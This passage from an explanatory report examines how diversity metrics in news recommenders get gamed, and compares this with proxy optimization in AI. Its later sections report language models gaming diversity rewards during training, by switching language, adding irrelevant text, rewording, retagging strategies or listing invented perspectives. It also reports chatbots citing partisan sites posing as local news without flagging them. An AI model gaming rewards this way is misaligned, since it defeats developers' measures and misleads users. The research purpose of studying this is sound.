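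Generative AI makes it easy to rewrite articles so that they get past duplicate checks based on wording. One person Yu and colleagues interviewed produced ten short versions of a single master article and checked each for factual accuracy. The researchers then had language models adapt 12 articles for five kinds of reader. The versions always kept the article's main idea, but they kept only about 75% of the details the researchers had marked as essential. When Google's Gemini wrote one version for language learners and another for specialists, about a third of the essential details found in either version appeared in only one of them.

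These tools have legitimate uses, such as producing simpler versions for people who couldn't follow the original. But five versions of G1, the article supporting the rent cap, would add five texts to the pool and no new position. A diversity metric based on word counts could place them far apart, while an embedding model would probably place them close together.

Copying can also mislead journalists. The interviewee who produced the ten short versions found that a seemingly useful source suggested by an AI tool could be an obscure outlet that had only reposted someone else's work. A story that cites both the original and the copy relies on a single piece of reporting.

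### Partisan sites that imitate local news

Some operators go further and create sites that look like independent local newspapers. In 2020 the *New York Times* described a network of about 1,300 such sites in the US that published articles ordered by Republican groups and public relations firms. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that the US broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races shortly before the November midterm elections. About half of the answers (19) cited at least one article from a network of similar sites that promoted Democratic candidates.

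One of these sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, said it covered Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. All 16 of its stories were about one candidate, Sean McCann, and its source code labeled them as news articles. Ten such sites each promoted one Democrat, and each of those candidates was also the sole subject of a second site, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for them. A recommender that measured diversity by counting outlets would count a candidate's two sites as two sources if both appeared on a page. It would also count the Beacon as local news, which many diversity schemes value.

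VisionHeight, a digital security firm, linked the ten sites to a group of 37 that mostly promoted Democrats. NPR could not identify the operators, so nobody has established whether they designed the sites for chatbots, search engines or voters arriving through advertisements. The case is better evidence that software accepts the imitation than that ranking rules caused it.

Other chatbots had the same problem. In September 2026 NewsGuard, whose reliability ratings several earlier studies used, published an audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local news outlet, and only one identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells labels that address this problem, but NPR found a similar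 rate in a separate test.

Chatbot citations differ from a news feed, and both tests asked about elections in places where genuine local reporting may be scarce. A feed that reserves slots for underrepresented areas would face the same shortage. Relying on fewer outlets doesn't solve the problem either. Carragher found that ChatGPT's citations were more concentrated than web traffic in 61 of 76 countries, yet ChatGPT still cited a site with only 16 stories in NPR's test.

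### AI-written news sites

Generative AI has also made it cheaper to run a site that looks like a newsroom. NewsGuard keeps a count of what it calls AI content farms. According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, a site qualifies if a significant share of its content comes from AI, it does not disclose this, and its layout suggests that people wrote the articles. Software flags candidates and analysts check them.

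Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues report in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* that the count had reached 3,006 by 17 March 2026. NewsGuard said the total had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. If that rate continued, the total would have reached about 5,700 to 7,500 by mid-December 2026.

Counts of AI-generated news sites depend heavily on the definition and the search method. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that by July a researcher had identified more than 15,000 in French alone, about five times as many as NewsGuard had counted in all languages four months earlier.

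In 2025 the French technology site Next reported that Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles in Google's mobile app, had promoted AI-written French sites. Discover selects articles by predicted interest, so the report isn't evidence that a diversity rule caused this. A rule that favoured unfamiliar sources could make the problem worse, because a newly registered site is unfamiliar to every reader. If a recommender gave a bonus to the first article from each source, someone who created 50 sites in a day would earn it 50 times.

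### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 ranking change is the best-documented case of publishers adapting to a metric meant to capture a value. That January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) over passive reading and watching. The company said the change would strengthen ties between friends and improve users' well-being, but it was also worried about a decline in comments and other activity on the platform.

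Facebook measured meaningful interaction with a points system, according to internal documents the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in September 2021. A like counted for one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text for five, and a significant comment or reshare for 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a post with 1,000 likes would earn 1,000 points, while a post with 100 likes and 100 long, angry comments would earn 3,100. The score measured how much people wrote to each other, whether or not they were glad to have done so.

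Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook later in 2018 that its new algorithm rewarded divisive posts and pressured his staff to produce bad content. Political parties in Europe made similar complaints. Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm. Facebook's data scientists warned of unhealthy side effects on political and news content, and found that misinformation and toxic material were especially common among reshared posts.

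The *Journal* reported that staff proposed weakening the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health posts, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other subjects if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI). By then MSI had become a company goal as well as an input to the ranking.

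Facebook responded that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. This is a fair reply to the claim that the algorithm polarized society, which the documents didn't establish, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that parties and publishers changed what they posted. The evidence for that claim is fairly good because it includes the parties' and publishers' own accounts of what they did and why. However, the Polish figure is one team's estimate, and some complaints came from publishers who had lost traffic.

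The MSI case is relevant to diversity metrics because a measure of interaction between opposing sides would have a similar flaw. If a recommender rewarded articles that drew comments from both supporters and opponents of a rent cap, an insulting article might score higher than O1, the serious argument against the cap. The comparison is limited because MSI did not measure diversity, and a newspaper that reranks its own articles has far less power over other publishers than Facebook had.

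### Editors who score their own stories

Some newsrooms have editors judge the value of each story instead of inferring it from readers' behaviour. At Swedish Radio, the public broadcaster, editors score stories on criteria that include news value and public service value, and software uses the scores to order stories for listeners. The editors know what the scores are meant to measure, which is an advantage over counting comments or topic labels.

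They also work on the stories they score, or alongside the people who do, so they have a reason to score generously. Suppose two desks publish equally good stories, and their scores follow the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. If the highest-scoring tenth of stories get the best slots, each desk gets half of those slots. If one desk starts adding half a point to each of its scores, its share rises to about 71%.

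The other desk can restore the balance by adding half a point too. The stories then rank in the same order as before, but the average score is half a point higher. A manager comparing this year's scores with last year's would see an apparent improvement in public service value. On a scale with a maximum, repeated rounds of this would also push more stories to the top score, until the scores no longer separated the best stories from the merely good ones. The incentive to do this is not evidence that editors at Swedish Radio have inflated their scores.

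Editors also can't score stories that never reach them. Yu and colleagues found that journalists used AI tools to look for sources and angles before writing, and mostly treated gaps in the results as problems of accuracy or prompting. In one of the researchers' checks, two of three AI systems failed to find the relevant figures in a publicly available German investigation, and the third gave incorrect ones. All three answered correctly once they had the web address. An editor who didn't know about the investigation could give full marks for range of sources to a story that left it out.

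## Ways to detect and limit gaming of diversity metrics

Vrijenhoek and colleagues, who designed the RADio metrics, warned that people could misuse them. One risk is ethics-washing, or adopting a metric as a formality. Another is what they call gamification, in which outsiders learn how a metric works and use it to promote their own content. Vrijenhoek later warned that an organization could also exploit the metrics' flexibility by choosing definitions that make its own recommender look good.

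Their main safeguard is a procedure for adopting a metric. Technical, editorial, management and business staff first agree on what the recommender is for. If its purposes conflict, such as finding relevant articles and introducing unfamiliar views, they state the conflict. They choose the metric's attribute, target and expected range only after this discussion. By the end, everyone should know what the metric simplifies and what it can't measure.

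Vrijenhoek tried something similar with staff at the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*. The staff designed their own metrics in workshops, and the researchers calculated simplified versions on the newspaper's public data. Staff had defined newsworthiness as the share of hard news, but decided this was a bad approximation after seeing the results. The researchers had counted articles in the lowest quarter for page views as "niche", and a participant objected that an article might have few clicks "because it was just bad". The four sessions therefore exposed two poor proxies before anyone optimized them. They were less useful for finding gaps in viewpoint exposure, since participants cared little about equal political representation. Several participants also lacked confidence in reading the graphs.

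People can spot a poor diversity metric by discussing it, but a metric that fails only when a recommender optimizes for it may look sensible to everyone, so finding it requires tests.

### Bad pages as test cases

One way to test a diversity metric is to write obviously bad lists and see whether they score low. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, apply this idea to sets of points, and distinguish between using a metric to compare two sets and using it to build one. For example, the average distance between 16 points in a unit square is highest, at 0.91, when four points sit on each corner. An even spread scores only 0.71, so average distance fails at both tasks.

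A metric that fails when someone optimizes it also fails at comparison, because it ranks a bad set above a better one. But a metric that compares sets badly can still be useful to optimize. Minimum distance drops to 0 if a set contains one duplicate, however varied the rest is, yet maximizing it spreads items out well. A newsroom could therefore build pages by maximizing minimum distance and judge them with a different metric.

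Mironov and Prokhorenkova require that a diversity metric rise whenever the distance between any two items grows, penalize duplicates, and change smoothly with distance. None of the 14 existing metrics they examined meets all three requirements. They built two that do, but both take too long to compute for practical use. Their analysis covers only distances, so it can't reveal a mislabeled article.

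The rent-cap pool allows a test that includes labels. The table compares a good page with three bad ones. The divergences are square roots of the JS divergence, and lower values are closer to the target. ILD counts two articles as different if their topics differ. The software mislabels Z, the conspiracy article, as an ordinary argument against the cap.

| Page | Articles | Topic entropy | Topic ILD | Divergence from equal topics | Divergence from equal positions | Serious positions |
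|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | G1, O1, H1, S, W | 1.37 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0 | 3 |
| One-sided | G1, G2, G3, S, W | 1.37 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Scattered | Z, S, W, R, T | 2.32 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Swapped | G1, Z, H1, S, W | 1.37 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0 | 2 |

The scattered page has no serious article about the cap, yet it gets the best possible score in all three families when the labels are topics. The topic metrics also can't distinguish the good page from the one-sided page. A position target detects both of these bad pages, but it gives the swapped page a perfect score because the software accepts Z as a replacement for O1. None of the metrics in the table can detect that swap, so someone would have to read the article or check the credibility of its source.

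Writing these test pages takes an editor perhaps an hour per debate. The test can find only failures the editor has thought of. It also becomes less useful if developers adjust a metric until every test page gets the right score, so the editor should hold back some pages for a final check.

### Baselines, list length and settings

Baselines take less work because they need no editor. A developer compares the recommender's scores with those of random lists and lists of the most popular articles. In the rent-cap pool, a random page has an average topic entropy of 1.34 bits, and the one-sided page, which contains the five most relevant articles, has 1.37. The good page also has 1.37, so topic entropy can't distinguish it from the random or popularity baseline. But a reranker that produces the scattered page easily beats both baselines, so a developer who ran only this check would wrongly conclude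 that the reranker had succeeded.

Baselines can also show that a metric rewards something irrelevant. *RecSys Challenge 2024* (Kruse, Lindskow et al., 2024) reports results from a news recommendation competition that used *Ekstra Bladet*'s data. A baseline that recommended the most-clicked articles had the highest intra-list diversity (ILD), at 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the winning entry and 0.75 for random choice. Yet it used only 2% of the articles, so readers kept getting the same few. On the MIND dataset, by contrast, the most popular articles had the lowest ILD of any list tested, so developers need to run the baselines on their own data.

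Developers can also compare lists of equal length, as Park did. If a large pool is split equally among five topics, random lists of five articles have an average entropy of 1.61 bits, and random lists of ten have 1.98. A site that lengthened its page from five slots to ten could report a 23% gain in diversity without changing how it selects articles. Comparing each list with random lists of the same length removes this gain. This comparison takes only computing time, but it can't detect wrong labels or weak articles.

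Developers should also recalculate the score with other bins, categories and rank discounts. Vrijenhoek and colleagues plotted one attribute of one set of recommendations in several ways and got very different patterns. Schirmer and colleagues recommend that a measure stay stable when someone adds or removes a single extreme item. Position divergence on the good page fails a similar test, because removing O1 raises it from 0 to 0.44.

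The jump is justified here because the page has lost a whole position. Sensitivity checks therefore need interpretation, and they can't find an error that all the settings share. They also give developers many versions of a score to choose from, so someone may report whichever looks best unless the team chooses the main version in advance.

### Scores the reranker did not optimize

Reporting relevance alongside diversity shows whether a gain in diversity came with a loss of relevance. Heitz, Inel and Vrijenhoek (2024), in *Recommendations for the Recommenders*, describe their RecSys Challenge entry, which aimed for both accuracy and diversity. It scored 11.1 on novelty, against an average of 5.8 for the top three entries, but its AUC was 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The method often had no prediction for the articles it had to rank, so it put the newest first, and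 the researchers attribute the gain in novelty to that rule. Without the AUC, sorting by date would have looked like a successful diversity method.

Recommenders with similar relevance scores can also recommend very different content. According to Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, the two best entries were one AUC point apart, but news made up 42% of one's recommendations and 4% of the other's. A useful report would list relevance, the share of the pool that reaches readers and the share of low-credibility sources next to the diversity score. In the rent-cap example, a source rating would flag the swapped page, but it would miss a dull or misleading article from a reputable outlet. Most ratings also require money or staff time.

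Held-out measures help detect gaming because they measure the goal in a way the reranker never used. If a reranker optimizes topic entropy, an editor could count the serious positions on a sample of its pages. This would reveal pages that cover many topics but include few serious positions. The held-out measure must have its own source of labels, because if the same classifier supplies both scores, a mislabeled article can raise both.

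A held-out measure gradually becomes a target if a team keeps using it to choose between versions. The version that scores best will usually look better than it is, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The team should measure that version again on new pages before reporting its score.

External targets protect against a publisher changing its own pool. Suppose a site aims to reflect the mix of positions in its pool and then drops O1, the only article against the cap. The page G1, G2, G3, H1, S now matches the pool exactly and has a divergence of 0. If the target came from a poll in which 50% support the cap, 35% oppose it and 15% prefer public housing, the divergence would be 0.45. The poll costs money and will miss positions the pollsters didn't offer. A poll-based target also wouldn't suit the deliberative model, which calls for equal space.

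### Reading what the reranker chose

Human review works best on the articles a reranker selected. The classifier described earlier correctly labeled 89.5% of a pool of 1,000 political articles, so an editor who read 50 of them at random would find about five errors. Among 50 articles flagged as minority positions that were also more relevant than the average mainstream article, about 44 would be mislabeled. Either review would take a little over three hours at four minutes per article, but the random one would leave the editor fairly satisfied with the classifier.

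Reviewers should also read some unflagged articles, because if they read only flagged ones, they can't find the minority articles that the classifier missed. Mixing pages from before and after reranking and hiding the scores helps keep reviewers from knowing which pages are meant to be diverse.

Reviewing published articles also misses the sources that journalists' AI tools left out, so Yu and colleagues consider human approval insufficient evidence of editorial control. Under the EU's AI Act, however, AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Yu and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight requires the ability to inspect and influence important decisions, which formal responsibility doesn't guarantee.

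### Asking readers what they learned

None of these checks measures whether readers learned anything from a more diverse page. Asking readers whether a list seemed diverse doesn't help much, because several studies cited by Vrijenhoek found that they have trouble telling diversified recommendations from ordinary ones. Vrijenhoek also describes an experiment by Mattis and colleagues on different versions of the alternative voices metric. The effects on goals such as tolerance and political participation were small at best, and the researchers had difficulty defining an alternative voice.

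Stray and colleagues' experiment on social media feeds is a good model for measuring outcomes separately from the ranking. They registered ten main outcomes in advance, including news knowledge, hostility between parties and time spent on the platforms. Three of these changed significantly when results were pooled across the five algorithms. Add News, the only algorithm designed to increase news knowledge, didn't measurably do so, but a platform that tracked only the share of news in the feed would have reported success.

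The outcomes did not include whether participants could recall an argument from the other side. A newspaper could test this directly by randomly assigning readers to pages with and without the reranker. Two weeks later, it would ask them for the best argument against their own view of the rent cap, and graders who didn't know which version each reader had seen would score the answers.

Such a test needs many readers. If 20% of the ordinary group can give a serious opposing argument, detecting a rise to 25% with 80% power takes about 1,090 answers per group. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, 16,823 people answered the opening survey and 3,739 (22%) answered the last one. At that rate, the newspaper would have to recruit about 4,900 readers per group. Small publishers would probably need to share the cost or test only their most important changes.

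A live experiment with a minority of readers also won't show how publishers respond to a ranking rule, since they have little reason to adapt to a trial. Stray and colleagues say their design couldn't estimate such effects. They hope creators would respond to their algorithms by making more constructive content, but their experiment couldn't detect creators learning to game the algorithms either.

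### Who runs these checks

Research software now makes some of the checks easy. Heitz and colleagues compared their framework, Informfully Recommenders, with eleven other open-source packages. Six of the eleven included metrics other than accuracy, but only one supported online experiments. Informfully has five traditional and five normative diversity metrics, and it can pass its recommendations to an app for studies with real readers. It can also build deliberately unbalanced training and test sets, for example in political viewpoint, to show how a recommender performs on a skewed pool. This is close to a bad test page, although it tests the recommender and not the metric.

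Informfully makes the RADio code easy to import, and Vrijenhoek worries that developers will run it without understanding what it measures or deciding what to do about the results.

The RecSys Challenge shows how hard it is to reward diversity fairly. *Ekstra Bladet* said it was interested in editorial values, but the competition ranked entries only by AUC, so teams had no incentive to optimize for anything else. Each entry also chose from lists averaging about eleven articles, and only the top choice counted. Heitz, Inel and Vrijenhoek recommend that future organizers define their diversity goals, run several leaderboards and test the best entries with live users, as the 2017 challenge did.

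Live tests would be a clear improvement, but a diversity leaderboard could make gaming worse. If a leaderboard had ranked entries by intra-list diversity (ILD) in 2024, the popularity baseline would have beaten the winning entry, and teams would have had a reason to copy the baseline. Organizers could reduce this risk by announcing the goal and having editors judge a sample of each team's lists, instead of ranking teams on a published formula.

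Public broadcasters have acknowledged that they lack good measures. Vrijenhoek and colleagues quote a 2021 article in which a BBC team said it still needed metrics to capture the values in its editorial guidelines. Staff at the German public broadcaster ZDF wrote that year that evaluating public values was more complex than measuring the usual machine-learning scores. Neither statement includes a test that other newsrooms could copy.

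### How much to disclose

Keeping a diversity metric secret makes it harder for publishers to game, but they may soon work out what it rewards. Suppose an aggregator secretly favours the tag "rents", and selects 30% of articles with the tag and 20% of similar articles without it. An outlet that assigned the tag at random would need about 290 articles with the tag and 290 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 articles a day, that would take 29 days.

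Secrecy also doesn't stop an organization from gaming its own metrics, and it hides honest mistakes. If researchers hadn't published the ideal score for representation, outsiders couldn't have worked out that it was impossible. Vrijenhoek argues that defining a metric forces an organization to specify what it cares about, so outsiders can criticize the definition even without access to the code.

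Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. The rule covers services that distribute their users' material, such as Facebook, but not small companies or newspapers that recommend only their own articles. Under other articles, the largest platforms must assess risks to media pluralism and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling.

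Article 27 doesn't require platforms to disclose the formula or exact weights, so a platform can comply while withholding details that would help someone game the system. It could publish the purpose, the attributes it measures, the target and regular results, but keep its test pages and exact cutoffs private. Article 40 lets regulators require the largest platforms to explain how they design and test their recommender systems, so regulators could still inspect the private details.

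Outsiders can't always check a metric's results, even when its definition is published. Because of internal data protection rules, Holzleitner and colleagues could not share the data from their experiment at Aftenposten and reported only rounded numbers. Other researchers therefore can't recalculate the section Gini, though they can criticize how it was used. An independent auditor with access to the logs could recalculate it, but this would take time and require the newspaper's cooperation.

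### Weaker optimization

A developer can also limit how much the reranker exploits a metric's errors by lowering λ, the metric's weight. This helps when the metric is wrong only at extreme scores, but a reranker with even a small weight on topic entropy still favours the football report over O1.

A threshold goes further, because gains above it earn no credit. Li and colleagues use a related idea to evaluate recommenders. They judge a list's scores on traditional metrics by how close they are to those of a chosen target mix, rather than to 0 or 1. A list therefore gets no extra credit for spreading party mentions more evenly than the editors wanted.

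Thresholds can still fail when the reranker favors relevance. Requiring at least three positions improved the odds of a good page earlier because the reranker chose at random among the pages that passed. A real reranker would choose the most relevant one. Z is more relevant than O1 in the earlier example, so if a page passes with O1, H1 and one article for the cap, replacing O1 with Z makes the page more relevant, and the software still counts three positions. The reranker therefore always includes Z, and the page never meets the goal.

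With a quality floor that removes Z, the same rule chooses G1, G2, G3, O1 and H1, which cover all three serious positions. For a short news page, requiring a minimum number of positions therefore seems better than maximizing a diversity score, provided that editors check the articles that satisfy the requirement. The minimum can become the norm, though, because once a page has one opposing article, the rule doesn't reward finding a better one.

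Applying the rule over a week instead of to every page gives the reranker more flexibility. Vrijenhoek warns that a greedy reranker aiming for political proportionality could put the largest party first on every page, and suggests that readers might find the same mix monotonous. A 15% share for the opposition comes to three quarters of an article on a five-slot page, but about five articles over seven daily pages. The site could then show them on days when good opposition articles were available. It would have to count only the pages each reader opened, because otherwise it could place all five on the day with the fewest visitors.

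## The comparison with proxies for values in AI systems

Choosing a weight for a diversity metric is a small case of what AI safety researchers call value alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the values of the people it serves. In general, people hold a value they can't measure directly, engineers give software a proxy for it, and optimizing the proxy leads the software to cases where the two differ.

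Some of the field's best-known examples are recommenders. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes clickbait as one of the earliest recognized cases of a misaligned recommender. Systems optimized for clicks favoured attention-grabbing headlines, so companies such as Yahoo and Facebook added dwell time as a signal, meaning the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the recommendations. Most large systems later moved to classifiers trained on clickbait that people had labelled.

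The researchers found the same pattern elsewhere, with a company noticing a bad outcome, turning it into labeled data and adjusting the ranking. They object that this is reactive and that one fix can cause the next problem. For example, optimizing for time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They also cite Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" as an explicit proxy for well-being. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, whose authors include specialists in journalism and AI alignment, uses political diversity in a working news recommender as its example of turning a value into something a company can optimize.

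### When a proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the general problem. A person cares about L attributes of the world, each with a minimum value, and prefers more of each. The attributes compete for shared resources, so they can't all be high at once. The designer gives the optimizer a proxy that covers only some of the attributes.

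Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the optimizer has settled while an omitted attribute is still above its minimum.
2. Lowering that attribute slightly frees some of the shared resources.
3. Spending those resources on an attribute in the proxy raises the proxy score.
4. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible score, so the optimizer would not have settled there.

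This alone doesn't prove harm, because gains in the included attributes might outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives the conditions under which harm is certain. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough. Optimizing the proxy then eventually lowers the person's well-being below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm is used.

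The paper's worked example is content recommendation, where total value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can't sum to more than 100, and no attribute can fall below 0. Suppose a site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. If the site optimizes revenue and engagement equally, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to 0. Optimizing diversity alone ends lower, at 10, with diversity at 10 and everything else at 0.

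### Five slots and no quality term

The shared resource on a news page is its slots. Suppose a debate has five positions. The pool has plenty of articles for the most popular position, all rated 8 out of 10 for quality, and one article for each of the others, rated 7, 5, 2 and 0. An editor values a page at the sum of its articles' quality ratings plus 4 points for each position included. The reranker maximizes the number of positions and adds the better articles first.

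| Positions on the page | Total quality | Value to the editor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 44 |
| 2 | 39 | 47 |
| 3 | 36 | **48** |
| 4 | 30 | 46 |
| 5 | 22 | 42 |

The metric improves at every step, but the page is best with three positions and ends up worse than it started. Each new position adds 4 points but lowers quality by 1, 3, 6 and then 8 points. The loss depends on how bad the worst articles are, which is the theorem's condition about minimum values. If the last two articles had a quality of 5, each would take away only 3 points, and the value would keep rising, to 50.

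The theorem assumes that optimization can continue indefinitely, but this reranker makes only four swaps, so the harm to a single page is limited to that of five bad articles. A relevance term limits it further if readers avoid bad articles, though they may not, as with Z, the conspiracy article in the rent-cap pool.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. On this page, the rule would allow no swaps, because every alternative has a quality below 8. It would prevent the two helpful swaps as well as the two harmful ones.

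The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. The designer includes the attributes that matter most in the current state, lets the optimizer run briefly, looks at the result and chooses attributes again. The guarantee of improvement holds only close to the starting point, and only if the optimizer never lowers an omitted attribute without some gain in the proxy. A reranker that ignored relevance could break that condition, because it might choose either Z or the serious article O1, which earn the same diversity credit. A newsroom could do the same by raising the required number of positions one at a time and having editors judge each version. In the example, the editors would stop at three positions.

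### Rewards for varied answers

The closest match to diversity reranking is in the training of language models. Training a model to give better answers tends to make its answers more alike. When researchers asked one of Meta's models four times for a good place to buy a leather wallet, it named Amazon every time. To counter this, developers add a reward for diversity during reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

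Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested a reward that multiplied each answer's quality score by the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On competition mathematics, the model often raised the diversity score by switching to another language or adding irrelevant reflections. In one case, it solved a geometry problem, then described what it had learned and rated the problem's difficulty.

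They also tried a classifier that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. They trained it on human judgements for open-ended prompts and on another language model's judgements for mathematics. The table covers an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended prompts and a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

| Reward | Distinct answers, open-ended prompts | Mathematics, correct in one try | Mathematics, correct at least once in 128 tries |
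|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.28 | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × new wording | 3.59 | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Quality × new meaning | 5.49 | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The mathematics results are good evidence for the classifier, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the classifier. The count of distinct answers is weaker evidence, because the benchmark counts them with a classifier trained on the same human judgements.

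Judging diversity by meaning can also fail. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained for diversity solve problems in different ways, such as by algebra or geometry. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach. Its groupings matched the human reference labels on 85% of pairs of solutions, while any two human annotators agreed with each other on 80% on average.

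One of the methods Lee and colleagues examined was DIVER, which rewards varied text or varied equations. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes how DIVER tries to prevent gaming by capping the diversity reward and giving it only for correct answers. Lee and colleagues found that text diversity still rose mainly through rewording, with 80.6% of the gain coming from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 16 correct solutions covered an average of 1.96 approaches before training, 1.76 after training for quality alone, and 1.52 and 1.57 after training with DIVER's two rewards. For a smaller model, the average was slightly higher with the reward for varied equations (1.88) than with training for quality alone (1.79).

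Lee and colleagues then rewarded variety of approach directly, using a smaller model as the judge. The results depend on who measures them:

| Training | Approaches, according to the judge used in training | Approaches, according to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Quality only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Quality and judged diversity | 1.66 | 1.43 |

Compared with quality-only training, the diversity reward left variety about the same according to the judge used in training, but made it much worse according to a judge not used in training. A news site that uses the same classifier to build its pages and report on their diversity would have only the more favorable measurement. The experiment used one small model and mathematics problems, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

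Other evidence is more favourable. *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that counts phrases marking a change of direction in a model's reasoning. In a sample, 83% of these markers came with a genuine change in content. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.57 between the counts and an embedding-based diversity score, but this adds little support because Lee and colleagues found embeddings poor at telling similar approaches apart.

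*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares several rewards for training a model to give varied answers. Rewarding diversity alone produced the highest diversity scores, but accuracy collapsed when the model was asked for varied answers. The paper's main method gives an answer credit for diversity only if its quality passes a threshold based on what the original model achieved on the same prompt. It also applies separate penalties for excess length, switching language and odd formatting.

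With the gate, 100 requests to name a shade of blue produced 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original model, and average accuracy on general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The gate works like the earlier suggestion to leave Z in the pool but give it no diversity credit. But in a version of the model that reasons before answering, the gate didn't protect quality on a creative-writing benchmark, where diversity tripled while the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

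Labels on a language model's answers, like labels on news articles, can be changed without changing the content. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), a model tags each answer with the strategy it used and earns a bonus for correct answers that use a rare strategy. It could earn the bonus by changing only the tag, so the developers check each tag against the answer. A publisher who retags a housing article as politics is also changing only the label, and checking the tag against the article would catch this.

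### Scoring the range of views in an answer

Some researchers want a language model's answer to a contested question to include every reasonable view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. It distinguishes this from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Similarly, a news recommender could include every position on the rent cap or match each position's share of the pool.

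Several benchmarks now score AI answers on their coverage of viewpoints. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two of them. OvertonBench uses human judgements to measure the share of viewpoints that an answer represents. PluralEval extracts opinions from real online discussions, groups them, and uses a model to judge which groups an answer expresses.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between OvertonBench's score and political neutrality, so evasive centrist answers are not a reliable way to score well. *POW* (2025) found that most models would argue for strongly left-liberal positions but not for authoritarian or economically right-wing liberal ones.

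A coverage score can also be a training target. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to list perspectives and then summarize them for the user. The main reward was the share of human reference perspectives that the list matched. At first, several listed perspectives often matched the same reference, partly because words repeated from the question inflated the similarity scores. The researchers masked those words and let each reference match only one listed perspective. On a separate test of coverage, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.7 after training, compared with 27.2 when it was only prompted to give several perspectives.

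The reward still leaves room for superficial success. Suppose people hold three positions on the rent cap, and a model lists those three along with seven that nobody holds. Its coverage is 100%. The reward's second term, for uniqueness, penalizes only perspectives that resemble each other, so the model would lose nothing for inventing seven distinct ones. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that coverage counts as evidence only if people actually support the views covered, which in this example is true of 30% of the list.

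The reward also depends almost entirely on the list, while users read the summary. A model could list all three positions and then write a summary that argues for one and merely names the others. A small bonus for repeating the perspectives' names would not prevent this. In news, the same thing happens when a page includes an opposing article in a slot that few readers reach.

Coverage can also look good while rare views remain scarce. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compares book reviews written by people and by models. The study grouped the sentences in 1,000 human reviews of each book by meaning, then measured how many of those groups appeared in the models' reviews and, using JS divergence, how far the proportions differed. Some models covered nearly the full range, but rarer perspectives were disproportionately underrepresented.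 A news site that counts positions without measuring their shares would miss a similar problem.

Researchers have tested few of these methods. Of the 29 works in Wu and Bodhwani's main comparison, only four aimed to cover the range of views, and none checked coverage separately for countries or social groups.

### Where the comparison fails

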